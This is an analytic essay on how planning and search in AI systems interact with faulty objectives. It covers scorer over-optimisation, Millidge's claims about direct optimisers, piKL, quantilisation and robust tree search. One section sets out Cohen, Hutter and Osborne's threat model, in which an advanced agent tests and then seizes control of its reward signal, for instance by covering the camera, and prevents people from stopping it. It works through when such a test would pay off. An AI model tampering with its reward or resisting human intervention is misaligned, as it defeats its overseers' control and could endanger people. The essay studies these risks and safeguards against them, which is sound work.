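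Tree search can exploit a faulty scorer faster than choosing among complete solutions can, because it selects at every step. Suppose a solution has ten steps. A program can write four complete solutions and keep the one that scores highest, or write four candidates for each step and keep the highest-scoring candidate each time. Both methods write 40 steps, but $d^2$ is 0.64 for choosing among complete solutions and up to 6.4 for choosing at every step. The extra selection is an advantage if the scorer is perfect, but choosing at every step did far worse than choosing among complete solutions with the imperfect step scorer that Cinquin and colleagues tested.

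The planner that Chang, Henaff and colleagues tested in continuous control had a similar problem with its value function. Taking the lowest of several value estimates helped because an action then needed a high estimate from every value function to score well.

### Millidge's claims about planners

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge claims that the distinction matters for safety because a planner, which optimises directly, can diverge arbitrarily from its past behaviour if it has enough computing power. He argues that a planner chooses by comparing predicted outcomes, and nothing in that comparison favours what it did before. More computing power lets it examine plans it could not previously reach, and one of these may score higher than its earlier plans and look completely different.

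The conclusion describes what is possible, but behaviour need not keep changing as the budget grows. In the game with the counters, a search that has solved the game will keep choosing winning moves however much longer it runs. The model also limits the divergence, since a chess program can only choose legal moves. Millidge notes that the main limit on such a planner is the exponential growth of its tree.

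A learned prior slows the change further, because PUCT takes a long time to try moves with a low prior. Both the prior and the objective therefore affect how far such a program departs from its past behaviour.

An amortised policy can fail badly in situations unlike those in its training, even though it isn't looking for new plans. KataGo's network lost every game to the ring attack when it played without search, and search made it somewhat safer. These results count against relying on Millidge's view, which is that he expects amortised systems to be safer because their behaviour should stay closer to their training data and be easier to predict before deployment.

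His other claim is that for direct optimisers "reward is very much the optimization target", whereas amortised agents repeat and generalise behaviour that earned reward during training. For a planner, this is true almost by definition, because the program scores each possible future by its reward and chooses the best. But in practice the target is the number the search computes. MuZero maximises predicted rewards plus a learned value, so its target differs from the real reward wherever those predictions are wrong.

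Millidge also argues that for a direct optimiser of unlimited power, the reward function is all that matters and all that people can control. But the model matters too, because two planners with the same reward function and different models can choose opposite actions. The designer can also restrict which plans the search may choose. Millidge thinks near-term systems are more likely to be mostly amortised hybrids than pure planners, though he describes himself as highly uncertain.

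### Would an advanced planner tamper with its reward?

"Reward" can mean a value calculated from a predicted state or a signal that reaches the agent from outside. If it is a signal, the agent may be able to interfere with how it is produced. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent probably would interfere.

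They imagine a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two explanations equally well: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is the number the camera sees. Putting a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera would show which is correct.

The argument rests on six premises, here in simplified form:

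1. The agent can form explanations of its environment at least as well as a person, so it will consider both explanations.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of an experiment.
3. Nothing in how it learns strongly favours the explanation its designers intended.
4. The experiment costs little under either explanation.
5. With enough ways to act, some way of taking lasting control of the reward probably exists.
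6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably prevent less capable agents, including people, from stopping it.

Together, the first four imply that the agent will test whether it can control the signal. If it can, the last two imply that it will do so and use its resources to protect that control, possibly at the expense of people's survival.

The test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the camera explanation is unlikely. Suppose the agent normally gets 0.6 per step for 100 steps, or 60 in total. If the camera explanation is true, covering the camera gives it 1 per step, or 100 in total. If the box explanation is true, the agent loses one step's reward by testing and gets 59.4. The test is therefore worthwhile if the agent gives the camera explanation a probability above about 1.5 per cent. Training that only makes the intended explanation more likely would not be enough to prevent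 the test here.

With only two steps left, the threshold rises to about 43 per cent. A short planning horizon therefore weakens the incentive, but it also prevents the agent from doing tasks that need long plans. The incentive would also be weaker if experimenting had serious consequences for the agent, for instance if people reliably noticed the first attempt and shut it down.

The argument applies to agents like AIXI, which learn about the world that produces their reward and plan their actions in it. Its premises do not hold for AlphaZero. AlphaZero's model contains only the board and the rules, so it cannot represent a plan to alter the computer that records the result, however long it searches.

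A designer might also define the reward as a function of the modelled world, so that covering a camera does not raise the score. This works if the designer can specify the right function and the model represents the relevant facts correctly. Nobody knows how to write such a function for a goal such as being helpful, and a learned substitute brings back over-optimisation.

Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) objects that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to it, and need not become something the trained agent wants. This is a good reason not to apply the argument to every agent trained with rewards. The objection is weaker for a planner that explicitly predicts its future reward and chooses the plan with the highest prediction. The argument Turner objects to is still theoretical, and its premises about what an advanced agent could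 achieve are much harder to test than those about how it plans.

### Staying close to a human policy

One reply to these problems is to limit how far the search may move from actions people would take. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, call their version piKL. It maximises expected value minus a penalty for differing from a policy $h$ trained to imitate people:

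$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big[\sum_a\pi(a)Q(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,h]\Big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(a)\propto h(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

A large $\lambda$ keeps the program close to the human policy, and a small one lets it approach pure maximisation. In chess and Go, search guided by an imitation policy predicted human moves better than imitation alone and played better. In the board game Diplomacy without messages between players, piKL predicted human moves as well as imitation did and played much better.

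A later Diplomacy program, Diplodocus, added reinforcement learning to this approach. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that two versions of the program played 200 games in a tournament with 62 people and ranked first and third by Elo rating.

piKL was meant mainly to play well with and against people, and it offers only limited protection against faulty objectives. Suppose people choose an ordinary action with a value of 0.5 in 90 per cent of cases, and a better action with a value of 0.6 in 9.99 per cent. They choose a harmful action in the remaining 0.01 per cent, but the program wrongly values it at 5.

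| $\lambda$ | Probability of the harmful action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.25 | more than 99.9% |

The penalty grows only with the logarithm of how unusual an action is, so a large enough error in the value estimate can overcome it. A larger $\lambda$ protects better against such errors, but the program gains less from its search and may miss good moves that people rarely consider.

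### Quantilisation

Quantilisation limits the effect of such errors in a different way. Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposes ranking actions by estimated value and drawing at random from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted base policy. In the same example with $q=0.01$, the harmful action is chosen with probability $0.0001/0.01$, or 1 per cent, and raising its estimated value from 5 to 5 million would not change that probability.

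More generally, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base policy. For any harm measured as a non-negative quantity, the expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that under the base policy. This bound holds whether the error is in the model, the evaluator or the objective, and a larger search budget does not weaken it.

The quantiliser performs worse than best-of-1,000 when the estimates are good. If values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, drawing from the top 10 per cent gives an average of 1.75, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000 samples. But in the earlier example with one badly overrated answer in 1,000, the quantiliser's average true quality is about 1.7, compared with −1.97 for best-of-1,000.

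The guarantee also depends on the base policy being safe enough. If that policy causes a disaster once in 1,000 decisions, a quantiliser with $q=0.01$ could cause one in every ten. Repeated decisions make this worse, because choosing separately at each of ten steps with $q=0.1$ can make a particular sequence of actions up to $10^{10}$ times as likely. Quantilising over complete plans keeps the factor at 10, but requires a base policy that already produces useful long plans.

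### Planning for the worst plausible model

Another reply is to choose an action that does reasonably well under every model in a set. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, build this into tree search. They start from a nominal model and define a set of models within a chosen distance of it. The search values each action by the worst case in this set:

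$$Q(s,a)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}[r]+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s').$$

$\mathcal R_{s,a}$ contains the plausible reward distributions and $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ the plausible probabilities for the next state. Suppose a safe action is worth 0.6 and a gamble gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. Ordinary search takes the gamble, but the robust search takes the safe action if the true probability might be as low as 0.5.

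Dam and colleagues prove that the estimate at the root converges to the worst-case value with an error of order $n^{-1/2}$, the same rate as for ordinary tree search. Finding the worst probabilities adds little computation to each update.

They tested the method on three small problems, changing only the probabilities of each action's outcomes. In FrozenLake, the program planned for a 30 per cent chance of slipping, while the real chance varied. The table gives success rates for ordinary tree search and for robust versions that use three different measures of distance between models.

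| Real chance of slipping | Ordinary search | Total variation | Chi-squared | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 18% | 55% | 58% |
| 30%, as planned | 10% | 12% | 35% | 32% |
| 50% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 20% |

The choice of distance matters, since total variation gave almost no improvement. The other two distances helped even when the probabilities used in planning matched the real ones, so their advantage cannot come entirely from handling a wrong model. Dam and colleagues suggest that more cautious decisions may also be more reliable here.

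A similar doubt arises in a gambling problem where the player bets repeatedly to reach a target amount. When the model used for planning assumed that the chance of winning each bet was at least one half, ordinary search put everything on a single large bet, which failed badly if the real chance was lower. The robust versions made smaller bets. But when a bet is more likely to win than lose, many small bets give a better chance of reaching the target, so ordinary search's plan was poor even under its own model.

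Robust planning gives up reward whenever the worst case is not the real one. Dam and colleagues call their framework "overly conservative" and intend to look for less cautious versions. The guarantee applies only if the real environment is in the set. A larger set makes this more likely but also makes the plan more cautious. Including several possible reward functions can also protect against uncertainty about the objective, but only if one of them describes what people want.
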